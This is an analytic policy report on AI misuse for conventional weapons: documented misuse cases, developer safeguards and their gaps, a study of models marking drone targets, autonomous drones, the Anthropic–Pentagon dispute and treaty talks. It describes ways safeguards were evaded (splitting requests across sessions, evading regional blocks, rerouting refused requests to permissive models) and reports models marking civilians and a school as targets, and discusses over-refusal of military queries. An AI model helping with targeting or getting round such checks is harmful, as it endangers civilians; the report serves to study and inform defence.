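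News coverage has often dropped these qualifications. The headline of Tucker's *Russia is weaponizing US-built AI to make killer drones* (2026) attributes to Russia what Anthropic attributes to freelancers. Raj (2026) writes in *Houthis used Claude to develop missiles, test-fired rocket* that Anthropic "admitted" that the users in Yemen were linked to the Houthis, but Anthropic's report contains no such statement. UA.News' *Anthropic says Houthis used Claude to develop missiles* mentioned the Claude case when covering the October 2026 missile strikes on Riyadh's airport, while acknowledging that no one had established a connection. Readers could easily conclude that Claude had guided those missiles.

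The cases can't show how common this kind of work is. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones, so they are not typical even of the misuse it found. They also leave out groups that hid their purpose well, groups that used an open-weight model from the start, and people who asked for help with a weapon, got nowhere and gave up, of whom there may be many.

Independent evidence could come from other AI companies whose services some of the groups also used. Anthropic passed its findings to those companies, and their records might confirm or complicate its account. Governments and United Nations panels are another possible source. They have traditionally investigated weapons programmes by examining recovered hardware, which works well because parts often carry serial numbers and makers' marks. This method would work less well for software, because a finished program need not contain any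 trace of whether a person or an AI wrote it.

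## How AI developers try to stop weapons work

AI developers require users to accept a set of rules, train models to decline some requests, and check users' text with one or more classifiers. Account bans usually come after these steps. These safeguards rely on different information, so they have different gaps.

### Six layers of protection

| Layer | What it works on | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
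| **Usage policy** | The rules a customer accepts | Anyone who ignores them |
| **Refusal training** | The current conversation | Aims the user does not state, and work in other conversations |
| **Classifiers** | Requests and answers | Weapons work that looks like ordinary engineering |
| **Account monitoring** | Patterns across sessions and accounts | Work done before anyone notices, and anything outside the service |
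| **Regional blocks** | Where the user appears to be | People who disguise their location or live in a permitted country |
| **Sharing findings** | What one company has learned about a group | Companies that do not take part, and models the group runs itself |

A usage policy gives the developer grounds to close an account, but it does not block weapons work by itself. Anthropic's policy forbids customers to design, produce or test weapons, to write software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement", or to put weapons on drones and vehicles. The company announced these rules on October 8, 2026, according to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*. They took effect on November 12, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, which tracks changes in the company's terms. An earlier version already prohibited weapons design. The new policy does not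 exclude whole industries, so a missile manufacturer may presumably use Claude for payroll but not for guidance software.

Google's rule seems narrower. In NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, which carries an interview by Bloomberg News, a Google spokesperson says the company prohibits unlawful uses and autonomous weapons that lack appropriate human oversight. That wording does not rule out weapons with a person in charge.

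Refusal training works best when users state openly what they want. In an Iranian operation that Anthropic disrupted, a user employed Claude to write malicious software. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards worked less consistently when the user split the work into smaller sessions.

A classifier is separate from the model that answers, so an argument that works on one may not work on the other. By September 2026, Anthropic had added classifiers for weapons development and high-yield explosives. It has used classifiers for longer in biology, and its experience there suggests what they can do. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for work to make a virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The block led investigators to a platform that was giving dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries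 where Anthropic offers no service.

Monitoring can connect requests that look unrelated, but it takes time. Through internal investigations, Anthropic found all four groups that were writing weapon software, but the group in Yemen had already fired its rocket before it was banned. Most of the Russian team's accounts contained only ordinary freelance work, so an investigator who checked only one of those would have found nothing wrong.

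The Russian team also got past Anthropic's regional block. A block that people can evade is still useful, because it is easier to prove that someone used a model from an unsupported region than to prove what they used it for. Anthropic banned the torpedo designer partly for using Claude from an unsupported region, although it could not identify the organisation behind the work.

Of a developer's safeguards, only sharing findings can affect a group's activity on other services. After the virus investigation, Anthropic banned the accounts and informed other AI companies and government authorities. The platform's operator regained access within days, then changed the platform so that requests Claude would refuse went to more permissive models from other companies. A warning from one developer therefore achieves little unless other developers act on it and have similarly strict safeguards.

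### Why weapon software is hard to recognise

A rocket club and a missile programme both need software that keeps a vehicle pointing the right way. A search team, a film crew and an attacker may all want a drone that follows a moving person. Anthropic's *Project Pilot* reports that models do better at detecting and following a person than at other drone tasks, so civilian and weapons uses overlap in the tasks where models are strongest. Often the main difference between the civilian machine and the weapon is what it carries, and the model has no information about that.

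Large projects are even harder to recognise. Someone who builds a drone needs a map display, a battery estimate, a camera driver and many other pieces, and a classifier that judges each request separately may correctly find each one harmless. Requests for help buying parts can look just as ordinary, and Anthropic describes those in the Moscow procurement case as "individually mundane". To recognise the project, a company has to connect sessions over weeks or months, which means storing and analysing more private work from its customers, the great majority of whom have done nothing wrong.

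Stated intentions are a poor guide to risk. In the biology part of its report, Anthropic observes that openly malicious users are often unsophisticated, since skilled ones describe their work in legitimate terms. Some may even believe the description. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research. A freelance programmer could likewise write code for one part of a weapon without knowing what the rest was for.

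These problems help explain why Rescorla (2026), who writes on AI and security policy, considers it "not practical to prevent model misuse by sophisticated users". The cases of the four groups that used Claude for weapon software support his view, since all four had expertise and got substantial help. But Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the Yemeni group's requests, and slowing skilled people down has some value even if they eventually succeed.

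Blocking more requests would catch more weapons work, but because such work is probably rare, most of the blocked requests could be legitimate. Suppose a million coding sessions involve drones or robots, and 100 of them belong to weapons projects. A classifier that catches 90% of the weapons sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the others will flag 90 weapons sessions and about 10,000 legitimate ones, so more than 99% of its alarms will be false. If the developer blocks every flagged session, thousands of students, farmers and engineers will lose legitimate help. If human reviewers check the flagged sessions instead, they will have to read about 112 for each real case. These numbers are invented, but any classifier used to detect something rare has the same problem.

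Soldiers can lose legitimate help as well. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 public models on questions written by veterans of the US Army and special forces. The researchers argue that current models refuse many legitimate military queries, especially about violence, terrorism and military technology, and that soldiers may need the answers urgently. They want military models that refuse less, so they have a stake in the finding. Still, someone who asks how a certain mine works could be planning to lay one or preparing to clear a field.

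### The Vals study

In November 2026 the evaluation firm Vals AI, whose customers include parts of the US government, published *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), an independent test of safeguards against targeting. The test included three exercises. It covered 14 models from eight developers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026).

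For the first exercise, the researchers built a 3D scene of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with soldiers, armoured vehicles, villages, civilians, ambulances and medics. Almost 200 camera views imitated footage from attack, bomber and observation drones, and the researchers asked the models to mark military targets. In the second, a model reported whether people appeared in a series of drone images. A simulated strike followed each positive report, and the model was then shown the result. The third used real satellite images of Minab in southern Iran, where a school stands next to a military complex. A US strike hit the school in February 2026 and killed more than 150 civilians, most of them children.

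The table gives results from the first exercise under ordinary instructions, as reported by NDTV and, for GPT-6 Astra, by IBTimes UK's *Claude's Terrifying Drone Warfare Weakness Revealed*.

| Model | Responses that marked at least one target |
|---|---|
| **Kimi K3.1 Pro** | 79% |
| **DeepSeek V4.1 Flash** | 78% |
| **Inkling 2 Small** | 78% |
| **Claude Fable 5.2** | 73% |
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | 71% |
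| **Claude Sonnet 5.5** | 36% |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 6% |

By these figures, Astra refused at most 94% of the time and Opus 5.5 at most 29%. The true rates may be lower, because some responses that marked nothing may have been answers rather than refusals. The figures also don't distinguish a box around a tank from one around an ambulance. Models drew both, and several marked surrendering soldiers.

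The models' willingness to help depended on the task. In one fixed sequence from the second exercise, Opus 5.5 refused about 90% of the time under ordinary conditions, perhaps because the consequences were visible. In another run, it helped identify four adults and two small children, and simulated explosives then hit them. The model then stopped helping and wrote that its answers seemed to serve as "the confirmation step before strikes on people". Most models kept helping after seeing casualties.

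When given the satellite images, Opus 5.5 marked the school as a military target in 22 of 32 attempts, while OpenAI's three models never did so under ordinary instructions. Vals had asked for military targets, so Opus 5.5 misidentified the school as well as failing to refuse the request. A more accurate model would not have marked the school but would still have helped with the targeting.

Claude models have become much more willing to mark targets. Opus 4.5, from November 2025, marked something in 6% of its satellite responses, and Opus 5.5 did so in 92%. Over the same period, the figure for xAI's Grok models fell from 44% to 13%. Vals connects the change in Claude to Anthropic's January 2026 revision of the "constitution" that sets out how Claude should behave. The timing fits, but Anthropic must have changed many other things between the two models, and its spokesperson did not directly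 answer Bloomberg's question about the revision. Grok's decline at least shows that models do not automatically become more willing to mark targets as they advance.

No classifier blocked any of the requests, and Vals found that the models' refusals were easy to weaken. One of the researchers told Bloomberg that he came up with the method in late October, after Anthropic had announced its weapons classifiers. Those classifiers may cover requests to develop weapons but not requests to mark images. The test is less informative about account monitoring, which can work over weeks and may lead to a ban long after a model has answered.

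Anthropic replied that the examples were "very clearly" against its rules and that it bans users who do this. It also said the study measured image recognition rather than competence in a real operation, and that new safeguards were coming. OpenAI said it prohibits the uses Vals simulated and is developing safeguards against misuse involving drones and drone software. Google said its models are not designed for these purposes. xAI and DeepSeek did not respond to Bloomberg.

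Vals did not test whether models would write code for a weapon, and its results are a poor guide to this because a model might label a picture but refuse to write the software that acts on the label. Vals also did not measure general targeting accuracy or compliance with the law of armed conflict, and it did not test the special versions that some companies supply to armed forces.

The study is indirectly relevant to code. According to UA.News' *Vals startup finds AI can be induced to label civilians as targets*, a summary of a TechCrunch report, the researchers consider large general-purpose models too slow and demanding for most live targeting from a drone. They see a more immediate risk that people will use these models to label large amounts of combat footage, then use the footage to train a smaller model that could run on board. The Russian freelancers trained a recognition model on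 such footage, so this concern is closer to documented practice than a chatbot that directs strikes.

### What open-weight models change

When someone downloads an open-weight model, the only safeguard that comes with it is its refusal training, and the developer cannot withdraw the copy. People can remove the model's tendency to refuse, though the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* reports that this often makes the model perform worse.

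How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that the open-weight models it had tested typically performed between its Sonnet and Mythos models on intelligence and weapons tasks. The gap varied a great deal between tasks, and Anthropic did not estimate it in months.

Kimi K3 matched Opus 5 and Mythos 5 at sorting people into categories of interest from simulated social media posts. Its median error in locating photographs was 385 kilometres, about the same as Sonnet 5's but ten times that of Mythos Preview, the best model. Kimi K3 did worse at the harder drone tasks, and its drone ended up more than 100 metres from the destination when there was interference with satellite navigation. Open-weight models therefore seem closer to the best closed models at analysing information than at writing flight software for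 difficult conditions.

A banned group can switch to an open-weight model, so a closed model's safeguards are most valuable for abilities that open-weight models still lack. All four groups still made the effort to get past Anthropic's controls, including the user in China who already ran another model on an internal network. This suggests that they thought the better model was worth the risk of discovery.

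### Conventional weapons in frameworks and laws

AI companies also publish safety frameworks, in which they state which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model reaches a certain threshold. The number of companies with such a framework more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists biological weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous replication and automated AI research among the abilities for which these frameworks set thresholds.

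The three largest developers each have a framework: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The European Union has a code of practice that developers of general-purpose models can sign to show they comply with its AI Act. The leading US state law is California's Senate Bill 53, from 2025. The table uses the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's.

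| | Main risks it names | Conventional weapons and robots |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | No category |
| **Anthropic** | Chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research | No category |
| **Google DeepMind** | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, misaligned models | No category |
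| **EU code of practice** | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation | Not named, but developers must look for other large-scale risks |
| **California's law** | Expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes by unsupervised models; models that evade control | Covered only in some cases where the AI itself acts |

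California's law applies to risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. If a person had a coding agent write software for a group of drones and used them to kill 60 people, the case would probably fall outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk, because the weapon is conventional and a person committed the crime. If an unsupervised AI system directed the same drones, the case could fall inside, because the definition includes conduct that would be murder if a human did it. The law therefore comes closer to covering attacks by unsupervised AI systems than to covering the misuse that Anthropic has documented.

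Naming a risk category does not guarantee strong protection either. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that companies have published fuller safety frameworks, but some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the decisions.

### Whether conventional weapons need their own threshold

A threshold for conventional weapons would commit a developer to stronger safeguards once a model could do certain weapons tasks. Its main advantage would be that it required tests before release. Anthropic added its weapons classifiers after it found people misusing Claude. The Vals results also suggest that companies build less protection where their frameworks do not require it, since the same companies run classifiers against biological and cyber misuse.

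The companies' existing limits on military use still leave some weapons work uncovered. Dorsey (2026) argues in *Testing the Limits* that "red lines" against fully autonomous weapons set a very low bar and draw attention away from tools that help people find and rank targets. The Chinese electronic-warfare software was such a tool, so a threshold that covered only autonomous weapons would have missed it.

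One argument against a separate threshold is that an engineered disease could spread from one release, while a drone attack needs more drones to reach more victims. This difference matters because OpenAI's framework concentrates on harms that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Developers would also have little basis for deciding where to set the threshold, since Anthropic's weapons tests did not measure uplift. A threshold set too low would restrict models merely for being good at robotics.

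These objections are strong against a rule that would delay the release of a general-purpose model, but much weaker against a requirement to test for weapons tasks before each release, publish the results and run suitable classifiers. The tests could build on Anthropic's simulated flights and Vals' images, if somebody adds a human baseline and an outside organisation runs them. Such a requirement would do little about open-weight models once people have downloaded them, which is a reason to test those models especially carefully before release.

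## Armed forces, language models and the rules on autonomous weapons

Most of these safeguards restrain ordinary customers, but an army can negotiate its own terms, run a model on its own computers or pay programmers to write code that a model won't produce. Armed forces also had weapons with some autonomy long before coding agents existed.

### Drones that attack without a pilot

A pilot usually steers an attack drone by watching its video, so an enemy can often defeat the drone by jamming its radio link. To counter this, the pilot can choose the target and an on-board model can keep the drone heading towards it after the link fails. Ukraine and Russia both field drones that sometimes complete the last seconds of an attack alone, according to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), a summary of New York Times reporting. If a person picked the target, the American directive would class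 such a drone as semi-autonomous.

Two claims published in 2026 go further and describe drones that chose targets themselves.

| | Ukrainian test near Chasiv Yar, around mid-2024 | Russian strike on Zaporizhzhia, July 6, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **What people decided** | The area to attack | The petrol station to attack |
| **What the drones reportedly did** | Cut their radio link, searched the area and attacked what they found | Chose a target near the end of the flight, but hit a wall before reaching it |
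| **Reported deaths** | "A couple of soldiers" | Three civilians |
| **Who makes the claim** | One Ukrainian drone maker | Ukrainian officials, drone experts and specialists who examined the wreckage |
| **Physical evidence described in public** | None | A small computer from the wreckage |
| **Response of the country that launched the drones** | No confirmation | No acknowledgement |

The Ukrainian claim rests on Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who told New Scientist that his side had sent ten drones to the front in what he called "Terminator mode". The magazine published the story on June 10, 2026, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* adds that he was speaking at a Ukrainian embassy press event, and that human-piloted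 drones flew over the area afterwards to see what the ten had hit. Nobody watched the drones select their targets, and a later flight over a battlefield cannot reliably show which weapon killed whom. His story is plausible, but it is one person's account of something that happened two years earlier, and he has an interest in it because he makes drones for a living.

Ukraine's government says it does not deploy weapons of this kind. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) adds that Ukraine prohibits the use of AI in the final stage of an interception. That rule is hard to reconcile with the reports of drones that finish attacks on their own, so official policy may not reflect what happens at the front.

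The claim about Zaporizhzhia is better supported because several people examined physical remains. Kramer reported it for the New York Times in August 2026. According to the news site The Insider, the drone's operators had sent it to a particular petrol station, and its AI had learned to recognise propane tanks. The American chip company Nvidia identified the computer in the wreckage as its own product. Yildirim (2026), in *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*, notes that Nvidia does not sell the computer in Russia, though resellers could have supplied it.

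The computer shows that the drone could run an on-board model, but not that the model made the final choice or that nobody could have intervened. We depend on the experts for those claims, and on Ukrainian officials who have an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. The many headlines about the strike come from the same newspaper report, so they aren't independent confirmation.

It is debatable how autonomous this drone was. People chose the petrol station and left the AI to find a tank there, which is a much narrower task than "attack anything in this area". The drone failed to get round a building and exploded nearby, killing three people the AI had not selected. The drone in Andon Labs' test had a similar failure when it flew into a wall. A machine can pick a target as instructed and still kill bystanders on the way, with no pilot to steer it clear, though public debate concentrates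 on machines that pick the wrong victim.

No report on either attack attributes any of the software to a coding agent. A model can recognise propane tanks without being able to understand language or write programs.

### Orders in ordinary language

Language models are also being used in weapons to turn a commander's orders into instructions for a group of machines. Scout AI, an American start-up, has demonstrated a strike in which a person gave an order in ordinary words. A large model interpreted the order and assigned parts of it to smaller models on a ground vehicle and on drones. The smaller models then sent commands to the steering software, and the drones found a truck and destroyed it. The demonstration came from the company selling the system, and one success is little evidence of how often the system would fail in combat.

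Anduril, which makes the Altius drone, has tested using language models to turn orders into instructions that both human pilots and drones can follow. In early 2026, the Pentagon opened a contest with $100 million in prizes for software that lets a person direct a swarm of drones by voice.

When a language model translates a person's orders into commands for weapons, it may also help select the targets, because orders in ordinary language are often vague. Suppose a commander tells a swarm to destroy the truck beside the airfield, and there are two trucks. If the system prompts the commander to choose, the commander selects the target. If it attacks the likelier one without checking, the machine has made part of the selection. An order to destroy "any vehicle that approaches the bridge" leaves nearly all of the selection to the machine. Whether the software counts as semi-autonomous or autonomous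 could therefore change from one order to the next.

Requesting an operator's approval each time would solve this problem for one drone but not for many. If 50 drones each send one operator a request every minute, the operator has 1.2 seconds for each answer. A human would still be in the loop but would hardly have time to study the picture.

### What a promise to stay in the cloud covers

Scout AI's division of labour follows from the size of the models. A model consists largely of numbers called parameters. At one byte per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 100 gigabytes of memory, and one with 10 billion takes up about 10. A small drone can more easily carry a computer with enough memory for the smaller model. Large models are also often too slow to steer a machine that cannot stop between commands.

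The obvious way to use AI models in a drone is to have a large remote model plan and a small on-board model react. The drone's designers have to decide beforehand whether it will turn back, circle until the link returns, or carry on without supervision when jamming cuts the link between the two models. If they choose the last option and let the on-board model pick new targets, enemy jamming will turn the drone into an autonomous weapon.

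OpenAI's promise to keep its models in the cloud does not prevent them from writing code for a weapon before its launch. They could also interpret orders while the weapon is connected to the cloud, or label images used to train a smaller model. Other terms of OpenAI's contract may forbid some of these uses.

A cloud gives a developer one advantage, but only if the developer can see what happens there. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic supplied special models called Claude Gov to the Pentagon or a contractor and could not see the prompts. A monitoring tool scored the prompts for risk, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the tool could not block anything. The company's limits on military use were purely contractual, and it had no technical means of enforcing them.

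### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, the terms for the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and those limits became the subject of the year's main dispute over military AI.

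In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what the country needs. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company.

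The Pentagon's best argument is that elected leaders and the officers under them should decide how the country fights, because they answer for it and a supplier does not. A phrase such as "lethal autonomous warfare" also needs interpretation, and the middle of an operation is a bad time to argue about a contract. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic had told the department to call in real time if it wanted an exception. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier that can withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if it has no wish to sabotage anything.

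Anthropic's best argument is about reliability. The company trained Claude and knows many of the ways it fails. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. The later Vals tests support him, since Claude Opus 5.5 marked a school as a military target in most attempts. Amodei also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, so the restriction did not force the military to fight without AI.

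Whether a model is accurate enough for these weapons and who should command an army are separate questions, so neither argument settles the other. The Pentagon could answer the objection about reliability with its own tests, which its directive already requires for autonomous weapons. But it had asked for a contract with no exception for uses that the model was not ready for, and the word "lawful" sets only a loose limit because governments have not agreed on a specific law for these weapons.

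OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon as Anthropic's talks collapsed. It accepted the clause on lawful use, and it says the contract bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI says this means the rules in force when it signed, so the limit would stay the same if the Pentagon later relaxed its directive on autonomous weapons. However, the existing directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" rather than approval of each strike, and it permits autonomous weapons that pass its reviews. OpenAI's limit may therefore allow some weapons that Anthropic's would have ruled out. Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's additional "safety layer" was "safety theater", though Anthropic competes with OpenAI and had just lost the Pentagon as a customer.

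### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon based the designation on two different laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

| | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, DC |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruling** | August 27, 2026, for Anthropic | September 25, 2026, for the Pentagon, by 2 votes to 1 |
| **Law behind the designation** | A military procurement law aimed at sabotage by an adversary | A supply chain security law from 2018 |
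| **Anthropic's control over Claude** | It cannot access, alter or shut down a model that the Pentagon has deployed | It trains the model and could in theory supply updates, so it can influence how the model behaves |
| **The Pentagon's motive** | To punish the company for public criticism | To respond to the company's refusal of an essential contract term |

The descriptions of Anthropic's control are less contradictory than they look. A deployed Claude model does not change and Anthropic cannot reach it, but Anthropic also makes the next version and trains any refusals into it. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the majority's finding that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Rita Lin, the San Francisco judge, looked at one such episode at the Centers for Disease Control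 and Prevention and noted that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

The courts also differed on how much to defer to the government. Lin compared the government's claim of a grave risk with what officials did. A day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, and the government later discussed using Anthropic's Mythos model in sensitive work. The appeals court considered it the job of the president and the secretary to balance such risks. At the hearing in May, one of the judges in the majority had called the model "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*), a description that fits every large language model, including those the Pentagon still buys.

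The appeals court's ruling leaves the second designation in force. On October 13, Anthropic asked all the court's judges to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had stretched a law meant for hostile foreign actors so far that it could apply to any government contractor, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, citing Reuters. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision was public by early December.

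In the meantime, federal contractors that rely on Claude face legal risk and possible disruption, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). But the designation has not meant a complete break. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which relays a CNBC interview and report, says the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

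In that interview, on November 20, Michael complained that Anthropic's terms forbid "battlefield management" and "weapons development", which covers much more than autonomous warfare. Eight days earlier, Anthropic's new usage policy had taken effect, banning customers from writing weapon software. He may have had that policy in mind, but it is unclear how far it would apply under a military contract. If it does apply, the disagreement now bears more directly on coding agents, because a defence contractor could not use Claude to write guidance software even for a missile that a person aims and fires.

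### The Geneva conference

If a contract allows every lawful use, the limits on use are those set by law. Governments have discussed a law on autonomous weapons for more than ten years, mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its protocols restrict or ban weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and a new protocol would cover autonomous weapons.

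The convention's members met in Geneva from November 16 to 21, 2026. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach, according to Khaama Press, an Afghan news agency that relays Reuters. The convention works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. A month earlier, a UN General Assembly committee had passed a resolution in which 163 states called for negotiations. The Assembly can pass resolutions by majority vote, but they are not binding.

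The conference ended with a compromise that gives a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate uses "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate". Before the conference, the experts had agreed on some elements of a possible instrument, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), but not on its legal status.

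A News reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and the Stop Killer Robots campaign called the mandate watered down. The UN secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026, which the conference did not achieve. The countries that objected in November can object again in 2028.

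Supporters of a ban could also negotiate a treaty outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Governments did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after talks under the convention had disappointed them. The United States and Russia joined neither treaty. If the countries that lead in building autonomous weapons stayed out of a treaty banning them, it would not restrain those countries directly, though it might still create a stigma against the weapons.

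### A new treaty or existing law

The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons. An attacker must distinguish civilians from combatants, must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and must take feasible precautions. A commander who launches an indiscriminate weapon breaks the law whether a person or a computer guides it. Opponents of a treaty on autonomous weapons say these rules cover any weapon, including those not yet invented. They also fear that careful countries would obey a ban while their enemies ignored it. Some argue that AI can make strikes more precise, in which case a broad ban could lead to more civilian deaths.

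Gerald Mako argues for a moderate version of this position in Small Wars Journal. He wants the United States to promote international standards for testing and accountability, and an expectation that a human remains involved in the decision to kill. He prefers these to a total ban, which adversaries may evade.

Supporters of a treaty reply that the existing rules depend on someone being able to apply them. A commander who doesn't know which target a weapon will strike, or when, cannot judge whether the harm to civilians nearby will be excessive. The ICRC therefore wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. It is also difficult to assign responsibility for a wrongful strike, because the programmer, the manufacturer, the commander and the government can each blame another.

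The Zaporizhzhia strike shows what a specific rule might add. Under existing law, a court could ask whether the people who sent a drone to blow up propane tanks in a city committed a crime. A new rule could apply before the launch and forbid anyone to use a weapon that chooses its own target in a built-up area and cannot be called off. Such a rule is easier for an officer to follow than a general duty to take care, and a breach of it is easier for a prosecutor to prove.

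The biggest weakness of a treaty on autonomous weapons is verification. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that waits for human approval before attacking may look identical to one that does not, and the difference can be a small change in the software. A drone that cuts its own radio link may also leave no video or operator's log. These problems are a good reason not to expect a ban to catch every violation, but a weaker reason to have no ban. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons already prohibits lasers designed to blind people, although it has no inspectors to look for them.

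The case for new rules seems strongest for weapons that target people and weapons whose effects nobody can predict, because existing law is least clear about them. The case is weaker for a machine that shoots down incoming missiles over open sea.

### AI-written software and armed groups

No known proposal for an instrument singles out AI-written weapon software. This hardly matters for a finished weapon, because the usual definitions depend on what the weapon does. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would cover the Russian freelancers' swarm just as it would a swarm built by human programmers.

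The larger gap concerns updates to already approved weapons. Many countries must by law review a new weapon before they use it, but they designed these reviews for equipment that changes little for years. Mako points out that a weapon can now receive an update a week after approval that greatly expands what it can do. Coding agents could make such updates far more frequent. If a review took a month and a coding agent produced a new version every day, an army would have to field unreviewed versions or leave about 30 unused for each one it approved. A legal instrument could address this without mentioning AI, by requiring a fresh review whenever an update changes what a weapon may attack or when it may attack without human approval.

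A ban on autonomous weapons would probably not cover code that has yet to be put in a weapon, because target-selection software on a laptop is not a weapon under any of the usual definitions.

The UN human rights office warned before the conference that autonomous weapons that target people could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminals unless states prohibit them. A prohibition could help indirectly, because fewer factories would make such weapons and groups would have fewer to steal or buy. It would do less to stop a group that assembles its own drones and has an AI write the software.

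The convention's members amended it in 2001 to cover civil wars, and in countries that accept the amendment its rules bind rebels as well as governments. A new protocol is unlikely to change the behavior of a group that already fires missiles at merchant ships. An attack on a crowd in peacetime falls under ordinary criminal law rather than the laws of war.

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member state to make the activities it bans a crime for everyone on its territory. A treaty on autonomous weapons could cover private builders in the same way, and police could then act against a builder before an attack. Enforcement would be harder than for chemicals, because software leaves no stockpile to find. It would also depend on which countries joined, and the freelancers worked in Russia, one of the countries that opposed binding rules in Geneva.

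## Tool access and sandboxing

Engineers limit what a coding agent can access so that it is less likely to drive a robot into a wall after misreading a request. Laws and contracts can restrain the people who use AI, but they cannot prevent this kind of error.

An AI model on its own only produces text, and the program around it carries out any commands in that text. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) gives the example of an expense claim, where Claude without tools can read the receipt but cannot file the claim. Similarly, a model without tools can write a program that starts a motor, but the motor won't start until someone or something runs the program.

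### From a simulator to a robot's controls

The table ranks some common tools by how directly they can affect the physical world.

| Tool | What a mistake can damage | What still has to happen before anything moves |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulator** | A simulated machine, which restarts at no cost | Someone loads the code on a real machine |
| **File system** | Documents, data and stored programs | Someone or something runs the changed files on a machine |
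| **Open internet** | Other people's computers and accounts | The agent gains access to a machine that is online |
| **Payments and orders** | Money | A supplier delivers, or a hired person does the work |
| **A robot's controls** | The robot and anything near it | Nothing, unless the robot has limits of its own |

The order is only approximate, because what a tool can affect depends on what other systems do with its output. For example, if the robots in a warehouse load whatever program is in a shared folder each night, an agent that can write to that folder can control the robots, even though it only has access to a file system.

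### Layers of confinement

The simplest barrier is to run the agent's code in a separate process. An operating system gives each running program its own memory, so a crash in the agent's code doesn't crash other programs. However, the code usually has the same permissions as the person who started it, so it can delete that person's files.

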